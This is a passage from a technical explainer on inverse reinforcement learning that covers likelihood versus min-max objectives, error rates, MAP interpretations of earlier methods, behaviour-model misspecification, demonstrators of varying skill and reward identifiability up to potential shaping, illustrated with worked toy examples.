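Their counterexample has two steps, two states $x$ and $y$, and two actions $a$ and $b$. The agent starts in $x$. Action $a$ leads to $y$, while $b$ leads to either state with equal probability. Rewards come only at the second step, where $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in state $x$ or $\theta_y$ in state $y$, and $b$ earns nothing. In the single demonstration, the agent chooses $b$, lands in $y$ and then chooses $a$. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 for the rewards $(\theta_x,\theta_y) = (2, 4)$ and 1.48 for (−4, 2). Halfway between them, at (−1, 3), it is 1.64, which is higher than at both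 ends, so the negative log-likelihood is not convex.

Because of the hump, gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to find the best reward, though it may still do so in practice. With unlimited data the hump would disappear, because the likelihood objective would be proportional to the convex min-max loss.

### How fast the error falls

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the error of the min-max weights $\hat\theta$ for linear rewards. Let $\theta_*$ be the weights that the method would choose with unlimited data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

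$$(\hat\theta - \theta_*)^\top H_* (\hat\theta - \theta_*) \;\lesssim\; \frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\kappa\, n^2}.$$

$H_*$ is the curvature of the loss at $\theta_*$, so an error in the weights counts only to the extent that it changes behaviour. $B$ is an upper bound on the size of the feature totals, and $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The effective dimension $d_*$ measures how noisy the feature totals are compared with the curvature.

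For large $n$ the first term dominates, so the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The relative entropy from the expert's trajectories to the learner's approaches its lowest achievable value at the same rate. Earlier bounds on the excess loss shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$, so reducing them tenfold needed a hundred times as many demonstrations rather than ten times.

The proof relies on the fact that the min-max loss depends on the demonstrations only through their average features, so any error in the weights must come from an error in that average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the curvature cannot change abruptly near $\theta_*$, so a small error in the average does not cause a large error in the weights. The squared error of an average over $n$ independent trajectories falls as $1/n$.

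The theorem requires bounded features and weights, a positive entropy weight $\lambda$, and independent demonstrations. The minimum number of demonstrations rises as $\lambda$ or $\kappa$ gets smaller. Every change in the weights must also affect behaviour. The commuter's two weights fail this last condition, since adding the same number to both does not change behaviour, but the theorem still applies to their difference. If real commuters follow the model, the estimate of 1.67 for that difference from ten trips is very rough, with a standard error of about 0.9. With a thousand trips, the standard error would be about 0.09.

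For the three criteria to agree, the expert need not be soft-optimal for any reward in the class or visit every state. But when the model is wrong, the weights converge to the best approximation within the class, which may not resemble what the expert wants.

A lower bound shows that no method can improve on the $1/n$ rate in general. Suppose the expert is soft-optimal for $d$ unknown weights, and the learner knows that they lie in some small region. Given enough demonstrations, every estimator has a squared error of at least $c\lambda d/n$ at least half the time for some weights in that region. In the proof, $c$ is about 0.00014, so the bound establishes the rate but is far too small to predict actual errors. When outcomes are certain and the model is correct, $d_* = \lambda d$, and the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants and logarithms.

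Chance events increase the effective dimension $d_*$ for the min-max method. In the gamble, with a true weight of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, $d_*$ is about 13.3 for the min-max method, of which 12.3 comes from the gambles' random outcomes. It is 1 for maximum likelihood, so the min-max method needs about 13 times as many demonstrations to estimate the weight equally well.

Maximum likelihood is the obvious choice for the gamble, where the problem is convex because there is only one decision. In longer problems, it may use the data better but be hard to optimise, while the min-max method is convex but sensitive to luck. It is not known whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute, even for environments small enough to list every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran no experiments, so it is unclear how much the difference matters on ordinary IRL tasks.

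The min-max method has a separate advantage for a learner that only needs a good policy. If the true reward is in the assumed class, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most $\lambda$ times the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies, plus twice the largest error in estimating the expert's expected reward. This holds even when no policy in the model can reproduce the expert's trajectories. The first term bounds the reward that the learner may lose because of the entropy bonus. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes this term, but it also removes the tie-breaker among policies that match the expert equally well.

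### Earlier methods as maximum a posteriori estimates

Another attempt at unification covers many more methods. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the posterior that Ramachandran and Amir defined, but look for its highest point instead of its mean. This point is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. To include methods that have no probabilistic model, they replace the likelihood with

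$$P(D \mid R) \propto \exp(\beta f(D; R)),$$

where $f$ is any score for how well the reward $R$ fits the demonstrations $D$. They then prove that five earlier methods are MAP estimates:

| Method | Score $f$ | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from trajectories | Value of the demonstrations minus the best possible value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same shortfall, in absolute or squared form | Gaussian |
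| Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method | The learner's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log probability of the demonstrations in the maximum-entropy model | Uniform |

The word "likelihood" is misleading in most of these rows. A true likelihood gives probabilities that add up to 1 over all possible demonstrations, whatever the reward. The maximum-entropy score has this property. To make the other scores add up to 1, one would have to divide them by a sum that depends on the reward, and the equivalence holds only without that division.

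For the commuter, leaving out the sum over the three routes changes the result. Let $d$ be the weight on motorways minus the weight on back roads. Ng and Russell's score for an average trip is $-0.25d$ when $d$ is positive and $-0.75|d|$ when it is negative, so the best value is $d = 0$, which means the commuter is indifferent between the two. Dividing by the missing sum, with $\beta = 1$, gives the exponential family again, and the best value becomes 1.67. Moving the sum into the prior does not help, because the prior would then depend on the number of trips.

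Choi and Kim also argue that the MAP estimate is better than the posterior mean. They give an example with five states in a row and two actions. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between, and the expert always tries to move right. When the data include the optimal action for every state, the MAP reward leads to the expert's policy, but the posterior mean leads to the wrong action in the leftmost state.

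The rewards that make a policy optimal form a convex set, so averaging over them alone could never cause this mistake. It happens because the Boltzmann-rational model also gives some probability to rewards that conflict with the demonstrations. The example's prior also favours the MAP estimate. It peaks at the true rewards, but Choi and Kim restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which moves its mean to about 0.47 and 0.54 for the two ends. However, the MAP estimate gave the right policy even under a uniform prior, while the mean chose the wrong action in two states.

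### Testing the priors

Choi and Kim compared the methods on smaller versions of Abbeel and Ng's grid. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution and recorded ten 50-step trajectories from an optimal expert. The table gives averages over ten sets of demonstrations for a 24 × 24 grid with 144 features. The value lost is the difference between the expert's value and that of the best policy for the learned reward. Lower is better in both columns.

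| Method | Prior | Distance from true weights | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | Gaussian | 1.26 | 16.32 |
| Maximum entropy | Uniform | 11.98 | 0.60 |
| Maximum entropy, MAP | Gaussian | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| Boltzmann-rational, posterior mean | Uniform | 5.67 | 0.80 |
| Boltzmann-rational, MAP | Uniform | 8.46 | 0.57 |
| Boltzmann-rational, posterior mean | Gaussian | 1.36 | 0.54 |
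| Boltzmann-rational, MAP | Gaussian | 1.30 | 0.45 |
| Policy matching, MAP | Gaussian | 1.10 | 0.42 |

The prior affected the weights more than the score did. Adding the Gaussian prior to maximum entropy reduced the distance from 11.98 to 1.22 and also improved behaviour. With that prior, the three scores gave nearly the same results. However, Choi and Kim had drawn the true weights from that same distribution, which a real user would not know.

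The results also support the earlier warning against judging a learned reward by its distance from the true one. Maximum margin planning came close to the true weights but lost by far the most value, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small number of demonstrations. Maximum entropy with a uniform prior was almost ten times as far from the true weights but performed well. A prior that keeps all the weights small can reduce the distance even if the learned weights don't reflect what the expert values.

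In a simplified car race, one expert preferred to drive fast and took 20.4 steps on average to reach the goal. The policy from the MAP reward took 24.8 steps, and the policy from the posterior mean took 33.0. Both learned rewards gave high speed about three times its true weight and penalised leaving the track, although the expert's true reward did not. For a slow expert, both methods recovered weights similar to the true ones.

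These results do not show that the MAP estimate is better in general. The earlier argument for planning with the mean reward implies that no other estimate can beat the mean on average if the prior and the behaviour model are correct. When the mean does worse, the cause must be a wrong prior or behaviour model, an inaccurate calculation of the mean, or chance. The grid experts were optimal rather than Boltzmann-rational, so the behaviour model was wrong. The MAP estimate was also much faster to compute. Choi and Kim maximise the posterior by gradient ascent and reuse a stored policy whenever it is still optimal for the new reward, which made their method another 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

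### What a shared form leaves undecided

Almost any method can be written as a MAP estimate. If a method maximises a score $g(R)$, one can call $e^{g(R)}$ the likelihood and add a uniform prior. Choi and Kim's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one score to another, and it does not imply that the five methods agree. For the commuter's trips, Ng and Russell's score and maximum entropy give different rewards.

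The common form is more useful for building new methods because it separates the fit to the demonstrations from the preference among rewards. A designer can then change one and keep the other, as Choi and Kim did when they added a Gaussian prior to maximum entropy. The common form also exposes hidden assumptions. For example, a prior that is uniform over the weights is not uniform over their logarithms, so describing the same rewards by the logarithms can change the MAP estimate, though it does not change the maximum-likelihood reward.

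Later work has extended the likelihood interpretation to other methods, including f-IRL, which learns a reward for states by making the learner visit each state about as often as the expert. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) argues that f-IRL essentially maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations when it measures the mismatch in visit frequencies by relative entropy.

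Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result also covers behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood. This is equivalent to min-max IRL with rewards of the form $r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s)$. Under such a reward, every state has a soft value of zero, so the luck term vanishes and the equivalence holds on any finite data, even when outcomes are uncertain. Behavioural cloning is therefore a form of IRL, although it needs no planning and its reward only encodes how often the fitted policy takes each action.

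## What each criterion assumes about the demonstrator

Maximum entropy and maximum likelihood can produce the same wrong reward because they assume the same model of how people make mistakes. Feature matching needs no such model if the goal is only a policy, because it copies the demonstrator's mistakes too. But recovering the reward requires deciding which recorded actions show what the demonstrator wanted and which were errors.

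### Three accounts of a mistake

If the demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, a commuter who takes road 1 on 99 days and road 2 on one day must be indifferent between the two roads, even if the one trip on road 2 was a mistake.

The noisy models treat a demonstrator's slip as a random event. Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy bonus gives any set of demonstrations a positive probability, even if only a trivial reward would make them all optimal.

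Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators can still behave differently. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train for a total reward of 1, or go to a bus station and choose among three buses, each with a total reward of 0.5. A Boltzmann-rational traveller with $\beta = 1$ compares the train with the best bus and takes the train 62% of the time. A soft-optimal traveller values the bus station at $0.5 + \log 3 \approx 1.6$, which includes a bonus of $\log 3$ for choosing randomly among the buses, and takes the train only 35% of the time.

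A soft-optimal demonstrator can therefore choose the worse option more often than the better one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer from this traveller's trips that the buses are better than the train by 0.6.

### Temperature and the scale of the reward

Researchers call $1/\beta$, the inverse of the Boltzmann-rational model's consistency parameter, the temperature, by analogy with physics, where heat makes particles move more randomly. (Some papers use the word for $\beta$ itself.)

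Behaviour reveals only the product of $\beta$ and the reward. Doubling every reward doubles every action value $Q^*(s,a)$, so if $\beta$ halves at the same time, the choice probabilities stay the same. If a commuter takes road 1 on 90% of days and road 2 on the rest, road 1's advantage in action value is 2.2 for $\beta = 1$, 1.1 for $\beta = 2$ and 4.4 for $\beta = 0.5$. The scale of the reward is also ambiguous for a soft-optimal demonstrator, who maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times causal entropy. Dividing this objective by $\alpha$ does not change the best policy, so behaviour reveals only $R/\alpha$.

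*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to treat an expert with an unexpected temperature as one with a rescaled reward. If the expert's $\beta$ is twice the assumed value, the learner looks for a reward twice as large. This works only if the larger reward is within the learner's size limit, and it does not cover deterministic experts.

A wrong temperature does no harm if the learner only needs to rank policies. It matters when something else depends on the scale of the inferred reward, such as a prior or a penalty on large weights. It also matters if the learner adds the inferred reward to another one, such as the cost of fuel, because the scale then determines how much extra fuel the learner would use for a faster trip.

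The trade-off also requires the temperature to be the same in every situation. Suppose a driver is distracted in traffic, with $\beta = 0.5$, and attentive on the open road, with $\beta = 2$. The better action is worth 2 more than the alternative in traffic and 1 more on the open road. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ everywhere infers a difference of 1 in traffic and 2 on the open road. It still finds the better action in both places, but wrongly rates mistakes on the open road as worse than mistakes in traffic.

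### Errors that repeat

More data reduces the effect of random errors, because the best action eventually stands out. It does not correct systematic errors, which push the demonstrator in the same direction. Suppose a commuter wrongly believes that a bridge is always congested, and takes a slower tunnel on 90% of days. With $\beta = 1$, maximum likelihood gives the tunnel a value 2.2 higher than the bridge's, and ten years of records would only make this estimate more precise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that such a reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's real one.

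Many human errors are systematic. For example, people often discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Someone may prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. No constant discount rate explains both choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reviews attempts to add such findings to models of behaviour. In one of these, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that better models reduce them.

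In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that demonstrations and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to determine both the behaviour model and the reward. An agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward, and the two explanations are about equally simple.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and training a model to predict rewards from behaviour. The model learns how behaviour relates to reward from data instead of relying on an assumed model of behaviour, but this helps only if people make similar mistakes in the new tasks.

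### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) covers which differences between the assumed and real behaviour models a learner can tolerate. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the real one, each mapping a reward to a policy. With unlimited data, the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$ for the true reward $R^*$ and returns a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate ask when $R_h$ is sure to have the same optimal policies as $R^*$, and when it is sure to rank all policies in the same order.

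For a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, they give an exact answer to the question about optimal policies. Suppose that the learner knows the environment and the discount rate, and that the real demonstrator takes every action with positive probability. Then $R_h$ has the same optimal policies as $R^*$, whatever $R^*$ is, if and only if

$$\arg\max_a \, \pi_R(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a \, Q^*_R(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every reward } R,$$

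where $\pi_R = g(R)$ is the demonstrator's policy under reward $R$. In other words, the demonstrator's most frequent actions must be exactly the optimal ones. The proof has two parts:

1. If the condition holds, the most frequent actions in the data are optimal under $R^*$. They are also optimal under $R_h$, because a Boltzmann-rational agent takes its best actions most often. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies.
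2. If the condition fails for some reward, let that reward be $R^*$. The Boltzmann-rational model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so the learner still finds a reward that fits perfectly. But under this reward the most frequent actions are optimal, and under $R^*$ they are not exactly the optimal ones.

The condition allows frequent mistakes, and the probability of a mistake need not depend on how much reward it loses. The distracted driver satisfies the condition, but the commuter who avoids the bridge does not.

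Ranking all policies correctly is much harder than finding the optimal one. The learner can still do it if the Boltzmann-rational model has the wrong $\beta$ or the soft-optimal model has the wrong $\alpha$, but not if either model is wrong in any other way. With the distracted driver, for example, the learner finds the optimal policy but misjudges which errors are worse.

Exact optimality tolerates no misspecification, even if only the optimal policies matter. Skalse and Abate place the soft-optimal model between the other two. The soft-optimal model can fail for a demonstrator who meets the condition above. If each bus is worth 1 and the train 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational traveller goes to the bus station 62% of the time. A learner that assumes soft optimality attributes this preference to the bonus for choice, and infers that the train is better than each bus by 0.6.

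### Small errors with large effects

A learner also has to assume a discount rate and a set of transition probabilities. Small errors in these can have large effects on the reward, although Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that the effects would be small. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure how differently two rewards rank policies on a scale from 0, for identical rankings, to 1. They prove that, for all three standard behaviour models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the transitions can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more.

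A learner that assumes the wrong discount rate can mistake borrowing for saving. For example, a person with a discount rate of 0.95 can accept an offer that brings a reward of 100 now and a loss of 105 at the next step. Accepting is worth $100 - 0.95 \times 105 = 0.25$, and refusing is worth 0. A learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.96 can explain the same behaviour by an offer that brings a loss of 95.75 now and a reward of 100 at the next step, which at that rate is also worth $0.96 \times 100 - 95.75 = 0.25$. At the true discount rate, the inferred offer is worth −0.75, so a planner using that rate would refuse it.

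A learner that plans with the same wrong discount rate would still accept the offer, as the person does, so the error need not prevent imitation. Prior knowledge can help the learner avoid the error. If it knows that the offer is a loan, it will not infer a reward for saving. Skalse and Abate suggest using such knowledge to restrict the rewards the learner considers, but warn that the true reward must remain among them.

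They also prove that no continuous behaviour model can guarantee that similar policies come from similar rewards. With $\beta = 1$, a person who values one action 0.02 more than another chooses it 50.5% of the time, while a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time. A tiny error in estimating the policy can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The person in this example is almost indifferent, and a strong preference is much harder to reverse. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every reward but does not show that large errors are typical.

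### Demonstrators with different skills

Data sets often mix people of different abilities. If a learner pools their demonstrations, maximum causal entropy matches their average features and so earns only their average reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) try to do better by estimating each person's skill. They model demonstrator $i$ as a soft-optimal agent with reward weights $\theta + \epsilon_i$ and inverse temperature $\beta_i$. The shared weights $\theta$ describe the true reward, $\epsilon_i$ is the person's systematic bias, and $\beta_i$ describes how consistently the person acts.

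The learner chooses all of these together to maximise the likelihood. The gradient for the shared weights is

$$\sum_i \beta_i \big(\tilde f_i - \bar f_i\big),$$

where $\tilde f_i$ contains the person's average feature totals and $\bar f_i$ the totals that the model predicts for that person. Consistent demonstrators therefore have more influence on the shared reward.

The demonstrations do not determine how to divide a preference between $\theta$ and the biases. The learner could set $\theta$ to zero and explain each person's behaviour entirely by that person's bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases in their neural-network version to discourage this, but they cannot guarantee that the method finds the true reward. The penalty also cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If all the commuters wrongly avoid the bridge, treating the avoidance as part of the shared reward gives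 the smallest biases.

In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, the method improved on maximum causal entropy by an average of 30.3%. These demonstrators suited the method well because they followed its own model and their biases averaged zero. In a simulated moon landing with noisy and biased demonstrators, the method achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's score, while the same algorithm without the skill estimates achieved 0.68 times that demonstrator's score.

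Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined games played by an expert program with games played by people. Estimating skill raised the score from 755 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,182 to 9,336 in Qbert. These results are good evidence of better policies, but Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered rewards only in the grid worlds.

A single skill level is also too simple a description of a driver who is good on motorways but bad at parking. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds an estimate of the probability that each action is optimal in each state. It aims to match the optimal policy rather than find a reward.

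### Limits on how much each demonstrator loses

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, avoids any assumption about how mistakes arise. Instead, someone declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward demonstrator $k$ loses compared with an optimal policy. The learner keeps every reward $r$ for which

$$\max_d \, r^\top d - r^\top d_k \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k.$$

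Here $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, rescaled to sum to 1, and the maximum is over the occupancy measures of all policies. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which gives the limits a fixed scale. The learner keeps the rewards that are in every demonstrator's feasible set. The conditions are linear, so a standard solver can handle them.

Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the intersection. It is certain to shrink the intersection if the new limit is below $\alpha/N$, where $N$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of time that the new one spends outside them. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 30% of the time elsewhere, any limit below 0.003 guarantees that the intersection shrinks.

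If some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and has a small average limit, every reward that remains makes the truly optimal policy nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues also prove a result that does not require a near-optimal demonstrator. Let $d^*$ be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy, and let $\tilde r$ be a wrong reward under which $d^*$ loses more than $\delta$. Suppose there is a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal, and a demonstrator $k$ whose loss under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of the limit. Suppose also that $d^*$ has a larger advantage over this demonstrator under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$. The demonstrator's loss under $\tilde r$ is then

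$$\underbrace{\max_d \tilde r^\top(d - d^*)}_{>\,\delta} + \underbrace{(\tilde r - r')^\top(d^* - d_k)}_{>\,0} + \underbrace{r'^\top(d^* - d_k)}_{\ge\, \epsilon_k - \delta} \; > \; \epsilon_k.$$

The wrong reward violates this demonstrator's limit, so the learner discards it. If the same argument applies to every such $\tilde r$, the optimal policy loses at most $\delta$ under any remaining reward.

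These conditions require the limits to be nearly exact, and they can fail even if somebody demonstrates the right action in every situation. Suppose two workers each divide their time equally between two tasks. One knows the right action only for the first task, and the other only for the second. The true reward is ½ for the right action in each task and zero for the wrong one. Each worker loses ¼, so limits of ¼ are exact. But a reward of ½ for the wrong action in each task and zero for the right one also gives both workers a loss of ¼, so the opposite of the true reward remains in the set.

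The learner therefore still needs a criterion for choosing a reward. Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators, on average, the largest advantage over a baseline policy known to be poor.

### How maximum entropy can stay wrong

Kim and colleagues also prove that a maximum-entropy estimator can stay wrong by a constant amount even when the limits are enough to nearly solve the problem. Their example has one state and two actions, and $a_1$ is the better action. One good demonstrator takes $a_1$ with probability $1-\delta$ and has a limit of $\delta$. Several bad demonstrators always take $a_2$ and have a limit of 1. The estimator assumes that all demonstrators have the same reward and fixes each demonstrator's $\beta$ in advance, possibly using the declared limits.

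Let $\Delta = r(a_1) - r(a_2)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the good demonstrator's limit rules out any $\Delta$ below about −0.01. But if there are two bad demonstrators and every demonstrator has $\beta = 1$, $a_1$ makes up only 33% of the pooled data, so maximum entropy returns $\Delta = \log(0.33/0.67) \approx -0.71$. Making $\delta$ smaller does not correct this estimate.

A lower $\beta$ for the bad demonstrators reduces their influence, but enough of them can still outweigh the good one. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any constant $C$ below 1, adding enough bad demonstrators makes the optimal action lose at least $C$ under the estimated reward. They prove a similar result for a method that learns from rankings of the demonstrators, because knowing that several demonstrators outperform a poor one does not show which of them is best.

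### Twenty people with one shortcut each

Kim and colleagues tested the two approaches on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals as shortcuts. Demonstrators used the portals they knew and otherwise took the best ordinary route. Each provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Portals each demonstrator knows | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 demonstrators |
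|---|---|---|---|
| One more than the previous demonstrator | Intersected sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more than the previous demonstrator | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One, different for each demonstrator | Intersected sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One, different for each demonstrator | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one portal, maximum entropy barely improved with more data. Nineteen of the twenty demonstrators ignored any given portal, so the most frequent action at its entrance was wrong. Skalse and Abate's condition excludes this kind of systematic error for a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality.

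A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. This rate averaged 0.702 for the new method and 0.323 for maximum entropy. The new method's rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five.

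### The reply from defenders of likelihood

Defenders of likelihood can object that Kim and colleagues fixed the temperature, with $\beta$ set to 1, for every demonstrator in both tests, including the grid test, where some demonstrators knew one portal and others knew nearly all of them. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method would have estimated these differences, but the tests did not include it. However, the new method also used a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator.

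Estimating the temperatures would not fix the two-action example. With two bad demonstrators and one good one, the learner can assume that $a_2$ is better and treat the bad demonstrators as perfectly consistent and the good one as random. This gives a log-likelihood of −0.69. If the learner correctly assumes that $a_1$ is better, it has to treat both bad demonstrators as random, and the log-likelihood is at best −1.44.

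Adding the declared limits to maximum likelihood as constraints would fix the example. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate of $\Delta$ would rise from −0.71 to about −0.01, so the optimal action would lose almost nothing. The new method's advantage in this example therefore comes from information about who is reliable, which a likelihood method could also use. The language-model test also gave the new method extra information. The method compared the demonstrators with a baseline that wrote "unknown" for every tool, which provided evidence that this answer was poor. The maximum-entropy method fitted only the demonstrators' solutions, most of which contained that word.

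Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are often unknown. Setting one requires knowing roughly how much reward a demonstrator loses under a reward function that nobody has yet identified. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, which requires some independent way to recognise good performance. Wrong rewards remain in the set if the limits are too loose, but tightening them too far can exclude the true one.

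## Whether the chosen reward works in a new environment

Even a learner with the right behaviour model and unlimited demonstrations can choose a reward that fails when the environment changes. Suppose there are three rooms, each with two buttons. In the first room, the left button leads to a room with a prize and the right button leads to an empty room. In the other two rooms, both buttons lead back to the first. The demonstrator presses left 73% of the time in the first room and presses both buttons equally often in the other two.

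For a soft-optimal demonstrator with $\gamma = 0.9$, two rewards explain this behaviour equally well. The button reward gives 1 for pressing left in the first room. The prize reward gives 1.11 for being in the prize room, which is discounted to 1 when the demonstrator chooses a button one step earlier. If an electrician swaps the wires, pressing left leads to the empty room. Left is still the best choice under the button reward, but right is the best choice under the prize reward.

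The two rewards differ by a potential shaping term, with a potential of −1.11 in the prize room and zero elsewhere. Both produce the same policy under the old wiring, and therefore the same feature expectations, causal entropy and likelihood, so none of the three criteria distinguishes them. A learner that keeps only the matched policy does no better, because after the swap it goes to the empty room 73% of the time.

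### What unlimited demonstrations determine

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour reveals. They assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities, the discount rate, the entropy weight $\lambda$ and the demonstrator's full policy. Their theorem covers any policy that gives every action a positive probability. For every function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward produces that policy and has $v$ as its soft value. The argument has three steps:

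1. As with the feasible rewards described earlier, the soft Bellman equations give
$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a].$$
2. If two rewards produce the same policy, subtracting one equation from the other removes the logarithm. The rewards then differ by $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a]$, where $\Phi$ is the difference between their soft values. This is a potential shaping.
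3. Conversely, take any function $v$ and use it in place of $V$ to define a reward. Let $g(s)$ be the difference between this reward's actual soft value and $v(s)$, divided by $\lambda$. The soft Bellman equations give $e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{\gamma\mathbb{E}[g(s') \mid s,a]}$. In the state where $g$ is largest, this implies $\max g \le \gamma \max g$, so $g$ is never positive. The same argument in the state where $g$ is smallest shows that $g$ is never negative. So $v$ is the actual soft value, and the reward produces the demonstrator's policy.

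Nothing in the behaviour restricts $v$, so even unlimited data determine the reward only up to potential shaping.

Economists had reached this result earlier. Kang explains that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that two rewards in a dynamic discrete choice model produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by such a potential. Economists cared about the question because they wanted to predict the effects of new policies. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of their old decisions may not predict those effects.

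### A unique policy with many rewards

Maximum entropy selects a single policy, the one with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's features, but different reward weights can produce that policy. Suppose one feature, with weight $a$, records whether the demonstrator pressed left in the first room, and another, with weight $b$, records whether they are in the prize room. Any weights with $a + 0.9b = 1$ produce the same maximum-entropy policy.

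Maximum likelihood has the same problem, because the likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that maximum likelihood and the min-max objective agree given unlimited data, so switching between them cannot remove the ambiguity.

In practice, some other criterion chooses among the weights that fit. A penalty on the squared weights selects $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.50$. After the swap, pressing left earns 0.55 and pressing right earns the equivalent of 0.45, so the learner prefers left. A penalty on absolute values puts all the weight on the button, because fitting with the prize alone would require a larger weight, 1.11. Both penalties put more weight on the button only because its reward arrives one step sooner, which is unrelated to what the demonstrator wants. With the reward centroid of Lazzati and Metelli, the learner also keeps choosing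 left.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the designer lists only features of the rooms, the button reward is no longer available. When the reward depends on the state alone, it cancels from the comparison between any two actions $a$ and $b$, leaving

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,b]\big).$$

In the example, the left side is $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$, so the prize room's value exceeds the empty room's by 1.11. Both rooms lead back to the same place, so their rewards must also differ by 1.11. The learner now correctly predicts that, after the swap, someone who wants the prize will press right.

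This still doesn't determine the reward up to a constant. The demonstrator always leaves the first room after one step and returns one step later, so we can't tell from their choices how much they like being there. Adding 1 to the first room's reward and subtracting 1.11 from each of the others doesn't change their behavior. This change would matter if a new button let the demonstrator stay in the first room.

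Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding this. A function of the state must be constant if, in each state, its expected value at the next step is the same for every action. With deterministic transitions, the condition has a simpler form called decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states.

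Gleave and Toyer illustrate decomposability with a grid coloured like a chessboard. If every move goes to an adjacent square, the agent always lands on the other colour, so no chain links a white square to a black one. Adding an action that lets the agent stay put links all the squares. They could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as simulated robots and Atari games are decomposable.

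Decomposability is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. If an environment has only one action, and it can lead to any state at random, all the states are linked, but the agent's behavior reveals nothing about its reward. Cao and colleagues prove that decomposability is again necessary and sufficient if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent effects equals the number of possible next states.

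The data can sometimes show that a state-only reward is wrong. If the demonstrator preferred one button in the prize room, where both buttons lead back to the first room, no state-only reward could explain that preference. But if the demonstrator simply likes pressing left in the first room, a state-only reward still fits the data, and the learner wrongly concludes that they want the prize.

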